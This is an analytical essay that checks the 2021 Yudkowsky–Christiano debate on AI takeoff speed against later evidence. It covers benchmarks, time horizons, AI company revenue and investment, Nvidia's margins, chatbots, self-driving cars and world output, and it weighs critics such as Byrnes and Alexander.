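METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over three and a half hours for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. These figures also suggest that progress sped up without a large step. However, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and says that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so they couldn't have shown a later jump from two days' work to two months'.

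### From ordinary to outstanding

Yudkowsky expected the time between when a machine could first do a task and when it surpassed the best humans to keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano thought this progression would take years, not decades. He suggested measuring how long AI took to go from weak to strong human performance, such as from the top 10,000 chess players to the top 10, or from a $50,000-a-year engineer to a $500,000-a-year one.

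| Domain | Starting level | Later level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Master, 1983 | Beat the world champion, 1997 | 14 years |
| Go | Strong amateur, 2012 | Beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 years |
| Contest programming | Average competitor, early 2022 | Perfect score on the university world finals problems, September 2025 | 3.6 years |
| Contest mathematics | Roughly average entrant in a US school contest, March 2023 | Olympiad gold standard, July 2025 | 2.3 years |

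The rows don't start and finish at equivalent levels, and an Olympiad gold is not the top of the human range. But the machines in the last two rows started from a lower level than those in the first two, which makes their speed more impressive. The passages got shorter, as Yudkowsky predicted, but still took years, as Christiano predicted.

A single family of models can cross the human range much faster than the field as a whole. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) compared its models with human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. GPT-4o outperformed 11% of them, o1-preview 62%, o1 89% and o3 99.8%. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced o3 seven months later, in December. That is fast even by Yudkowsky's standards, but the scores of o1-preview and o1 showed intermediate stages of the rise.

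DeepMind's AlphaCode had already reached the average competitor's level in programming contests in early 2022 by writing huge numbers of programs and filtering them. So general models were behind the best specialized system when their rapid rise began.

Driving shows that AI can still take a long time to cross the human range. Robot cars first finished a long desert race in 2005, and in 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of one metropolitan area. Christiano had named self-driving cars, translation and image recognition as fields where progress was "a long slog" because so many people worked on them. Programming contests are unusual because a computer can mark millions of attempts with little effort, which suits the training that reasoning models need.

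That also limits what we can learn about work from the table. Contest problems are short and clearly stated, unlike most of what a highly paid engineer does. Yudkowsky expected AI to start replacing the best-paid programmers very soon after it was replacing most $50,000 programmers, but no contest measures the time between those two stages.

### Could an average hide a core?

An index of general capability could easily fail to show the arrival of a core. Suppose that 2 of 40 equally weighted tests require real reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and that a new model raises the score on both from 5% to 80% while the other 38 scores stay the same. The average would rise by less than 4 points. Epoch's index isn't a simple average, but it also gives each model a single number, so it doesn't show a sudden gain of one kind separately.

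*General capability* makes a broader objection by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the size of each interval. It also notes that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. On this view, a straight line on the index shows that scores on the available tests rose in an orderly way, but is weaker evidence about the ability behind them. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty in 2021 when he asked what would go on the vertical axis.

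Individual results are therefore a better place to look for a core, and they vary widely. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the grid puzzles of the original ARC-AGI test, but its preview version scored only 0.37% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A person who can work out the rule behind a set of grids can usually work out the rules of a simple game too. Whatever Gemini had learned for the grids evidently did not carry over to the games, which strongly suggests that it lacked the kind of core Yudkowsky attributes to humans.

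The uneven abilities of later models are stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast than against his theory that general intelligence has a core. He can defend the theory by saying that these models are broader than GPT-3 but still shallow in places. His forecast, however, leaves little room for a lasting halfway stage, and by late 2026 machines had been in something like one for about two years, reasoning well about some unfamiliar things and badly about others.

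If Christiano is right that progress is gradual, the remaining gaps in capability should close one after another. If general intelligence has a core, many of them should close together, including gaps that nobody was training models to close. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like one gap closing, since the index kept rising at its usual pace. But that gap closed fast. Language models did poorly on the original ARC-AGI test for more than four years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 30% in four months.

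## Did money and economic impact follow either account?

Christiano defined takeoff by economic output, so test scores matter to his argument mainly as a sign of what customers will pay for. In the log of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him. But in September 2021 both men said enough about revenue, investment and growth to allow a rough comparison five years later. Few of their statements had dates, and several were about the last years before a decisive system, so most of the readings in the table are provisional. "Unaudited" marks figures from companies or the press that no auditor has checked.

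| Subject | Statements in 2021 | Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Christiano: under $10 million a year, then doubling yearly. Yudkowsky: neither stagnation nor a leap would surprise him much | One product passed $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 (unaudited) | Favours Christiano on direction but not pace; allowed by Yudkowsky |
| Investment | Christiano: trillions in research before the decisive period. Yudkowsky: close to prohibited | Four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 | Favours Christiano, but well short of his figure |
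| Nvidia | Christiano: its markup will shrink. Yudkowsky: no forecast | Gross margin rose from 65% to above 70% | Against Christiano so far |
| Companion chatbots | Yudkowsky: perhaps a $100 billion industry and a moral panic by 2031 | The panic came; apps earned about $120 million in 2025 (unaudited) | Allowed by both so far |
| Self-driving cars | Christiano: widespread before the end. Yudkowsky: approved in many countries by 2031 | About 400,000 paid driverless rides a week at Waymo (unaudited) | Allowed by both |
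| Machine translation | Christiano: $100 million a year, growing steadily. Yudkowsky: use could jump | No separate revenue figure for the largest services | Cannot be scored |
| World output | Christiano: a year of 10% growth before the end. Yudkowsky: AI mostly stays out of GDP | About 3.3% growth in 2025 | Slightly favours Yudkowsky; allowed by both |

### Coding assistants

Christiano guessed that Codex would quickly reach some revenue below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would exceed a set threshold, because only a big jump in value would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex or romantic chatbots.

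Most people who used Codex did so through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported 400,000 subscribers a month later. If all of them had paid, they would have brought in $48 million a year, but new subscribers had a free trial, so early revenue may have been close to Christiano's guess.

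Revenue then grew much faster than Christiano expected. If it had doubled yearly from $10 million in mid-2022, as he forecast, it would have reached about $120 million by February 2026. That month Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, so this one product was earning about twenty times the total he forecast.

Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025, and about six months later its revenue passed $1 billion a year. That is a leap for a single product, but programmers were already spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on Copilot and on Cursor, a rival code editor, and Anthropic had spent billions on the models behind Claude Code. Christiano's limit allowed yearly profits to jump from nothing to about as much as people had been spending each year on research. Claude Code's $1 billion was revenue, not profit, so it falls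 well within that limit.

Christiano was right that programmers would use poor assistants, then slightly better ones, long before anything decisive. Yudkowsky would have won his "anything else" bet on a strict reading, but he would also have won if Codex had failed completely.

Sales may overstate how useful the tools are. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. In the discussion recorded by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said he would see it as a sign of Yudkowsky's world if AI looked very smart but added little value. The gap between coding activity and releases is of that kind, though 30% more releases is a substantial gain.

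AI tools may already be affecting who gets hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

### The revenue of AI companies

Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by attracting money that technology companies already spent on research and development. He expected revenue in the trillions nearer the end.

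OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. Axios put it near $70 billion in late September, but that figure is much less certain because it came from unnamed sources. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July.

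All these figures are unaudited, and annualized revenue overstates what a growing company has taken in over the year. If monthly revenue rises evenly from $1 billion in January to $5 billion in December, the annualized figure in December is $60 billion, but the year's revenue is only $36 billion. Some of the reported revenue also comes from other AI companies, such as makers of coding tools that buy access to the models and resell it.

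Even allowing generously for this, the two companies' revenue was running at roughly $100 billion a year by August 2026. A comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* had called the size of this revenue before transformative AI "probably the biggest question", with a guess that it was then in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue growth from 2024 to 2025 was in that range.

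Anthropic grew faster. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly tripling every three months, the French site Clubic reported that May. The company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth, so it badly underestimated demand even with full access to its own sales figures.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post, warns against extending such curves without explaining what would keep them rising. It quotes a projection for OpenAI that found no other software company that had grown so fast with more than $4 billion in revenue. This is a fair objection to forecasts for 2030, but Christiano made his before most of this growth happened.

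Christiano had also said in advance that slow growth in AI overall would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he himself expected AI to grow to "absurd levels quite fast" while Yudkowsky's view was consistent with its staying small. The fast growth is therefore evidence for Christiano, but only moderate evidence, because Yudkowsky had allowed for a hundred-billion-dollar industry before AGI, though he expected it to sell companionship.

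### Trillions in research, or in buildings?

By things getting "crazy" before the end, Christiano meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He also expected chipmakers to expand so fast that they drove up the price of their inputs, and investors to finance much of this through speculative valuations of AI companies. Yudkowsky said this all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise that fast only if AI, like Bitcoin, earned huge profits that governments couldn't effectively forbid.

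Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Input prices also rose, and the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory chips to increase by more than half in the first quarter of 2026.

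But Christiano's trillions were for research and development, while most of this is capital spending. Amazon's share includes warehouses, and many data centres mainly serve customers. The four companies' annual reports show about $210 billion of research and development in 2024, including work on headsets, delivery systems and much else unrelated to AI. Some data-centre spending does pay for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training. Christiano's $10 trillion estimate for the whole project of building transformative AI did include data centres and chip manufacturing. The four companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about a tenth of that.

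A week later, Yudkowsky softened "prohibited". He said he would start to be surprised, though not "super surprised", if AGI had received more investment by the end of the world than one of TSMC's chip factories. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be about twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own.

Whether any project has passed $50 billion, the level he named as a slight sign of the world Christiano expected, depends on what counts as a project. No company has reported spending that much on training a single model, but the largest companies' data-centre programmes are well beyond it. The chip industry has passed it too, since a chip factory costs tens of billions.

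Christiano also asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that AI companies would never be worth tens of trillions of dollars before the end. Yudkowsky didn't accept that prediction. He replied that Soares, who broadly shared his views, had bought shares in AI companies. He had earlier pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin soared in value without much effect on housing or steel. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft were together worth about $12 trillion, though Alphabet and Microsoft also have large businesses that don't depend on AI.

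The investment record favours Christiano more clearly than any other item in the table. Companies spent on this scale before anyone had a decisive system, largely in the hope of future profit. He also argued that so much money prevents sudden jumps, which is a separate question.

### Nvidia's markup

Christiano expected competition to reduce Nvidia's markup, which he put at ten times the cost of its chips. He expected this to lower the price of computing, though more expensive silicon would offset some of the saving. He thought Google had caught up very quickly with its own chips. He gave no date for the change. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own but thought one year sounded too soon.

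Nvidia reports its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, but not the markup on each chip. The margin was 65% in the year to January 2022, which means an average price of 2.9 times cost, and 75% in the year to January 2025, which means four times cost. It fell to 71% the next year, when the company wrote off chips that it could no longer sell in China.

These averages don't prove that the markup on any one kind of chip rose, because Nvidia now sells far more data-centre chips, which probably always had higher margins than its gaming cards. But Nvidia kept its margins high while its sales grew enormously. Fortune reported in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centres.

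Christiano was willing to bet that TSMC's shares would outperform Nvidia's. Both fell sharply in the year after the conversation, Nvidia's somewhat further, so he might have won a one-year bet. By the end of 2025, however, Nvidia's share price was about eight times its level at the time of the conversation, and TSMC's was about two and a half times.

The result is more awkward for him because he had attributed Nvidia's lead to its market being small, and that market then became one of the most valuable in the world. Large customers have started to look to other suppliers. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips. Nvidia's lead may still erode, but this has taken much longer than "Google very quickly catching up" suggested.

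Yudkowsky declined to make a forecast, so he gets no credit for one, as Christiano had warned him. But he had observed that TSMC, and Intel before it, kept an advantage while competitors invested billions, and Nvidia is now another example.

### Companions, cars and translators

Yudkowsky imagined that within ten years romantic chatbots might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the subject of a growing, "arguably justified" moral panic. He didn't expect them to be more than mediocre by his standards. Christiano thought the technology would change first and people's habits afterwards.

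The panic over companion chatbots came about four years after the debate. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an anime companion called Ani to its chatbot. In September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, after parents had sued over the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom companions.

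The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that companion apps would take in about $120 million that year, around one eight-hundredth of Yudkowsky's figure. The estimate excludes payments made on websites and spending by people who use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for company. Yudkowsky's ten-year forecast runs until 2031, so it could still come true.

Yudkowsky said in the comments that he expected companion chatbots to earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars had "freedom-of-the-road". He thought a car that could handle 99% of road situations had almost no economic value unless somebody built new cities that fenced out other traffic. Christiano expected robot cars and trucks everywhere before the end, and suggested measuring progress by the revenue of services such as Waymo.

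Waymo sold an incomplete technology in existing cities by keeping its cars inside areas it had mapped in detail. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If an average ride costs $20, that is a little over $400 million a year. On these figures, neither industry had reached $1 billion a year, but driverless rides were ahead of companion apps.

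Regulators slowed self-driving cars without stopping them. California suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but let Waymo keep expanding. A few thousand cars are still a tiny fraction of American traffic, so the technology is less widespread than Christiano expected it to become.

Christiano valued machine translation at about $100 million a year and expected that value to grow by a factor closer to two than ten in a typical year. He expected most of the total growth, measured in doublings, to come in years when the value less than tripled. Yudkowsky thought the number of users might jump, but doubted that anyone could charge much for the service.

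The translation forecast has since become almost impossible to score. Google gives its translator away, and translation is one of hundreds of features in general chatbots, so their makers report no revenue from it. Yudkowsky's doubt about charging for translation looks sound, but nobody has a consistent count of users or translated words that would show whether use jumped. Christiano had warned that such counts depended heavily on definitions.

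Yudkowsky also argued that perfect translation would leave most trade barriers in place, because laws, not languages, keep out workers and many goods. That is surely true of migration, but better translation can matter a lot where the law already allows trade. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* that a new translation system on eBay raised exports through the site by about 11%.

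### Why is AI so hard to see in world output?

Christiano thought world output was very likely to grow by 10% in some year before the end, though perhaps too late for the result to be useful. Yudkowsky said this would be hard. The easiest route he could think of was someone using GPT-4 to fake a wave of public support for building houses. He wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, a sensible condition since the International Monetary Fund (IMF) later put 2021 growth above 6%.

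Growth then returned to normal. In January 2026 the IMF estimated growth of 3.3% for 2025 and forecast the same for 2026. Its figures are higher than the 2.8% usually quoted because it gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries than market exchange rates would. Yudkowsky predicted steady growth like this more firmly than Christiano did. But Christiano expected the acceleration to come late, so five ordinary years are only weak evidence against his view.

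World output is about $120 trillion a year. If the entire $315 billion increase in the four companies' capital spending were new output, it would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth. To grow 10% in a year, the world economy would have to add about $8 trillion more output than it does in an ordinary year.

The effect is easier to see in the United States. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of the economy. He cautioned that growth without the boom would not have been 92% lower, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. The calculation also doesn't account for imports, which include many of the machines. So far, AI has added to GDP mainly because companies are building data centres,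 and much less because of the work AI does.

Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep AI from having much effect on GDP. He told Christiano that the costs of aircraft and medicine were mostly regulatory and that building houses was practically illegal, and asked where a general AI revolution could happen. Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Cotra added that large gains could come in logistics, manufacturing and chip design, where there is little regulation and customers never see the process. Christiano and Cotra were broadly right about computing, where the money went first, but few of the other industries they listed have changed much because of AI.

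Regulation also doesn't explain AI's small effects in fields that are open to it. Nobody needs a licence to release an app, yet releases rose much less than coding activity. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These results suggest that companies are slow to reorganize, or that the tools still can't do enough of a job unaided. Yudkowsky's account of delay included companies' own bureaucracy, so he was partly right about this too.

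In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that deployment would speed up as AI improved, with an intermediate stage between slow, weak systems and fast, powerful ones. Coding agents fit this prediction well, since they went from launch to billions of dollars in under a year. Nothing similar has happened in factories or hospitals.

Neither man expected a machine to pass a full Turing test, in which it must convince a questioner that it is human, while the economy was still growing normally, so that result would count against both their views. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But those conversations lasted five minutes and the questioners were students and online volunteers, whereas Christiano had specified a questioner well above average at the task, with several attempts to learn what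 gives a machine away.

Yudkowsky said that even a 10% rise in world output would "feel much more" to him like part of a foom if it happened because the production of computing power had quadrupled from 2.5% of output. Christiano expected computer hardware and software, including the research behind them, to reach 10–20% of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. The four companies' capital spending for 2026 is about 0.6% of world output and rose 77% in a year. If investors kept paying for it to rise that fast and world output stayed the same, it would pass 2.5% in two and a half years and 10% in about five.

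## How do the participants and later critics read the record?

Several of the speakers first looked back on their arguments in early March 2022, when they answered readers' questions in MIRI's closing discussion thread. Christiano and Yudkowsky's last logged exchange was only three months old, and OpenAI's first reasoning model was two and a half years away. The speakers had little new evidence, so they mostly judged each other's ways of thinking. Ngo didn't expect more debate to help. He suggested that other people try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive his conclusions themselves. One reader asked whether the real dispute was about how sensibly companies and governments would behave. Rohin Shah answered that disagreements about "mechanisms of intelligence" seemed far more important.

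One such disagreement was about how to imagine a future AI. Yudkowsky had told Shah that any consistent story about how a machine works gives a gloomier forecast than freely combining attractive features. Matthew Gray, another participant in the thread, defended this with a toy example. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent would conclude that a quarter of numbers are both. Similarly, an AI that is useful enough to transform the economy but too shallow to be dangerous might be impossible, even if each half of the description sounds plausible.

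Shah replied that the opposite error is also possible. If "even" and "divisible by 4" are treated as independent, 12.5% of numbers should have both features, but 25% do, because every multiple of 4 is even. His real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. People had listed the abilities it would need, such as planning at several levels, teamwork and coping with hidden information, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would show them all. A standard reinforcement learning method was enough, with some care over the rewards and training conditions. The example partly supports both sides, since abilities that looked separate did arrive together, but they came from a method the field already had.

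A reader also asked what a future textbook on building AGI would contain. Shah expected it to be entirely about searching for good programs with a strict goal, which machine learning already does, and thought a radically different approach unlikely. Christiano doubted that there would be an AGI textbook, just as there is no industrialization textbook. If there were one, he guessed that about half of it would be better versions of known ideas. Ngo put most current machine learning in the applied chapters, after a theory of how networks work internally. These answers are useful because they predate reasoning models, and none of the three described a single missing ingredient.

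### The verdict of 2022

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (April 2022), Scott Alexander judged the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that more people agreed with Christiano but the debate had moved opinion towards Yudkowsky. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's doubling test a 69% chance of coming true, down by about 4% since the debate. In a survey of readers, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander called the two results similar, but a median of 7 puts the survey's readers on Yudkowsky's side. Both figures measure only who was more persuasive.

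Alexander's own reasons are more useful. Christiano had convinced him not to put much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. On self-improvement, he thought Yudkowsky also had to assume a wide range of ability, somewhere between a tool that helps programmers a little and a superintelligence, in which better AI brings no return. He doubted this because in some laboratories interns do much of the work and need the professor only for the hardest problems, so some levels of ability must suffice for two-thirds of research but not for all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI described something close to this in 2026, with AI doing a growing share of research under human direction, so he deserves some credit for saying so four years earlier.

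Gwern Branwen made the best objection to Christiano in the review. He argued that progress consists of S-shaped curves stacked on one another. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. In Go, programs that relied on tree search alone had stalled before AlphaGo. Saying afterwards that AlphaGo merely continued the trend ignores that the trend depended on the invention of a new method.

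Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument "a shell game". He said that surface abilities change abruptly, someone points to a smooth underlying trend, and then everyone is told to expect surface abilities to change gradually. Christiano called this "totally bogus" and again invited Yudkowsky to name his own measures.

Gwern's description fits what happened in 2024, when models without reasoning were improving slowly and a new training method took over. But the new method arrived before the old one had stopped working, as Christiano expects in a field where so many people are looking for new methods.

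### Are language models a detour?

In 2021, Yudkowsky expected AGI to need at least one more big insight beyond existing designs. He and Nate Soares sounded less sure of this in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though they didn't concede anything there about how abruptly AGI would arrive. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they wrote that the answer isn't clear. They noted that people used to say large language models (LLMs) could think only in a single pass, a limit that long chains of reasoning have since overcome. They added that other approaches might reach superintelligence soon even if LLMs don't, and that they hadn't written the book to warn about LLMs in particular.

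Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the firmest case that the core is still undiscovered. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million repeating units. Like Yudkowsky, he argues that one compact design was enough for everything from farming to rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Researchers have published dozens of theories, but a complete theory would let them write a program that does what the cortex does, and they have written only toy programs.

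Byrnes thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them capable quickly, but he expects it to stop helping once they know roughly what people already know. He contrasts LLMs with deaf children in Nicaragua, who grew up without a grammatical language and created one together. He thinks an LLM trained on data without grammatical language would never start producing it.

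Byrnes infers a sharp takeoff from this, though not necessarily one as fast as Yudkowsky's. He argues that a brain-like system can't get human-level understanding from text, so it has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. Most of the difficulty is in making it good enough for anyone to notice. He guesses that reaching superintelligence from there would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research, whereas *AI 2027* allows millions. He estimates that the system would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly in no time if a single training run passes both points.

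He also expects the training to take less than a thousandth of the compute developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would finish in 23 days at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford such a run.

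Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks self-improvement is irrelevant. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will have become so through a competence that extends to everything else, so the decisive step will already have happened.

### What would slow a new paradigm down?

In a 2022 list of disagreements, Christiano criticised Yudkowsky's judgement because Yudkowsky had expected a small group, rather than a large industry, to build superintelligence. Byrnes still expects a small group to build it, and he answers Christiano's arguments. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier. But he points out that suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and that the Riemann Hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof might turn out to be short.

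Byrnes's better argument challenges Christiano's claim that developers will already have used any ingredient that is an easy source of ability, so it won't cause a jump. Byrnes says this can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that a gradual takeoff requires a particular bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but holds it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

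One reader replied to the post that the first version of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and that closing that gap would take years. Companies would run the inefficient version in their largest data centres well before anyone could run an efficient one on a gaming computer. They would also combine it with LLMs and train it on human text, even though brains don't learn that way, because doing so would make money sooner. The reader added that one could explain the core of a modern LLM in about 30 pages, but that getting from there to present systems still took many years of work.

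The same reader argued against Byrnes using AlphaZero. In Go, ten times more computation seems to have improved a program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. A strongly superhuman player is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled one, and the reader estimated that closing this gap takes 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, the reader expected a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. At that rate, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would require nearly 40,000 times more computation, which even a rich company would need a long time to reach.

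This answers the challenge but doesn't refute Byrnes, because both his estimate of the computation and the reader's are guesses about the brain. Byrnes also argues that even if mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years, the superintelligence that follows will find an enormous number of opportunities that they were not clever enough to take, and will overwhelm them. He thinks adding two or three more stages doesn't help, because at least one of the steps will be large enough for the same thing to happen. So a halfway stage could last for years, as Christiano expects, without making anyone safe.

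Calling LLMs a detour explains their uneven abilities, their need for people to set the direction of large projects and the small effect they have had on world output. But this explanation is hard to test against LLM progress, because if LLMs are the wrong kind of system, their smooth progress is almost no evidence about the right kind. Byrnes wrote in June 2025, after GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so fitting the record up to then doesn't count as a successful prediction.

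He did make predictions that could prove wrong. He said that LLMs would not reach superintelligence with any amount of further training, "not soon, not ever", and that in research they would remain aids like a search engine or a code editor. The Olympiad golds came a month later, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of its research work. A search engine is no longer a good comparison for that work, though it is supervised and done on the company's own systems. It is still far from his example of real AGI, which is founding a company and taking it to $1 billion a year with no human help.

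Byrnes has not changed his view. Early in 2026 the podcast host Liron Shapira, surprised by how capable Claude Code had become while still behaving well, invited him back to discuss it. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, they again talked about brain-like AGI as a "qualitatively different" next generation. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his 2025 post, arguing that to the extent that LLMs improved through a long series of small algorithmic gains, as people often say, it is because they depend so heavily on data and computing power. He thinks a brain-like system wouldn't, so he doesn't expect it to need the same slow series of gains.

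### Did generality arrive in pieces?

The opposing case combines the views of several people. Ngo had proposed in 2021 that a continuous spectrum runs from memorized patterns to general intelligence, Christiano had said that later models would improve smoothly to human level, and Shah had imagined a textbook containing nothing but improved machine learning. Together, they hold that generality consists of many abilities, which companies develop one after another and sell as each arrives.

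RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* compares the training recipe to a cake, an image the AI researcher Yann LeCun introduced in 2016. Learning to predict huge amounts of text is the cake, training on examples of good answers is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. For systems that carry out long tasks, reinforcement learning may now take more computing power than the image suggests, but the order of the stages is the same.

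The industry analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel argued in June 2025 that AI would improve mainly through more reinforcement learning. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), they reported that the following months had borne this out, with major gains coming from the extra computing power that laboratories put into reinforcement learning. They were judging their own forecast, though they had published it beforehand.

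Reasoning models also changed some people's minds about whether the existing laboratories could reach superintelligence. One participant in the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* had alternated between expecting superintelligence within years and within decades, depending on whom he had last talked to. OpenAI's o1 moved him towards the shorter estimate because it showed that the big laboratories could find a new method when the old one brought diminishing returns. *AI 2027* persuaded him further by arguing that LLMs don't have to improve at everything, as long as they keep improving at the skills useful for AI research.

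The piecemeal view explains the order of events better than its rivals. Weak general systems came first, customers paid for them, and the companies with the most money made most of the advances. Its proponents also predicted much of this. They were vaguer about what would drive progress, and none of them forecast in 2021 that the next large gain would come from rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and programming.

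They also have to explain why some gaps last so long when models already have other abilities that seem to need the same skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved nearly all of one set of puzzles but failed at simple games. They can always say that the missing piece will come next, but unless they say in advance which piece and when, that claim is as hard to refute as Yudkowsky's habitual claim that a solved task is shallow.

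Yudkowsky's defenders reply instead that the stage he described hasn't started. In 2008 he defined "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades, and he was referring to the rise of a system already better than people at improving AI. Smooth progress before that point is compatible with a sudden rise after it, but harder to reconcile with his expectation that the earlier systems would be poor at AI research and earn comparatively little.

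### Is reinforcement learning the start of a core?

A third possibility is that both sides were partly right, and that training models to reason has begun to produce the compact, transferable procedure that Yudkowsky had in mind. In October 2025 the forum post *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* set out where this fits among the alternatives:

- LLMs are already generally intelligent and will improve continuously to superintelligence.
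- They aren't yet, but at some point they will become so abruptly, without a new paradigm.
- They never will, but they can automate research on LLMs anyway.
- They can do neither.

The second scenario is closest to this reading. Yudkowsky's 2021 examples of deep thinking included dropping the assumptions behind earlier answers and finding new ways to represent a question. A reasoning model does some of this when it abandons a failed approach and tries another. He had also rated a change of this kind as large before anyone made it work at scale, though he didn't identify it as the core. The people who now see the start of a core in reasoning models are judging in hindsight.

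A comment on *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) cites as optimistic evidence that developers have several times matched or exceeded the best humans at something by writing a reasonable number of tasks and automatic graders, without an impossible amount of data. It adds that such a system needn't be cleverer than people to matter. If it can do theoretical research at all and runs 100 times faster, it does 100 times as much, and some of that research will be on making it cleverer.

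A core should also work where there are no graders, but the record there is disappointing. People in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work whose quality is hard to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, this hope was one reason so many people, including the narrator, started to expect AGI sooner when reasoning models appeared. Many of them pushed their forecasts later during 2025 as less of the skill carried over than they had hoped.

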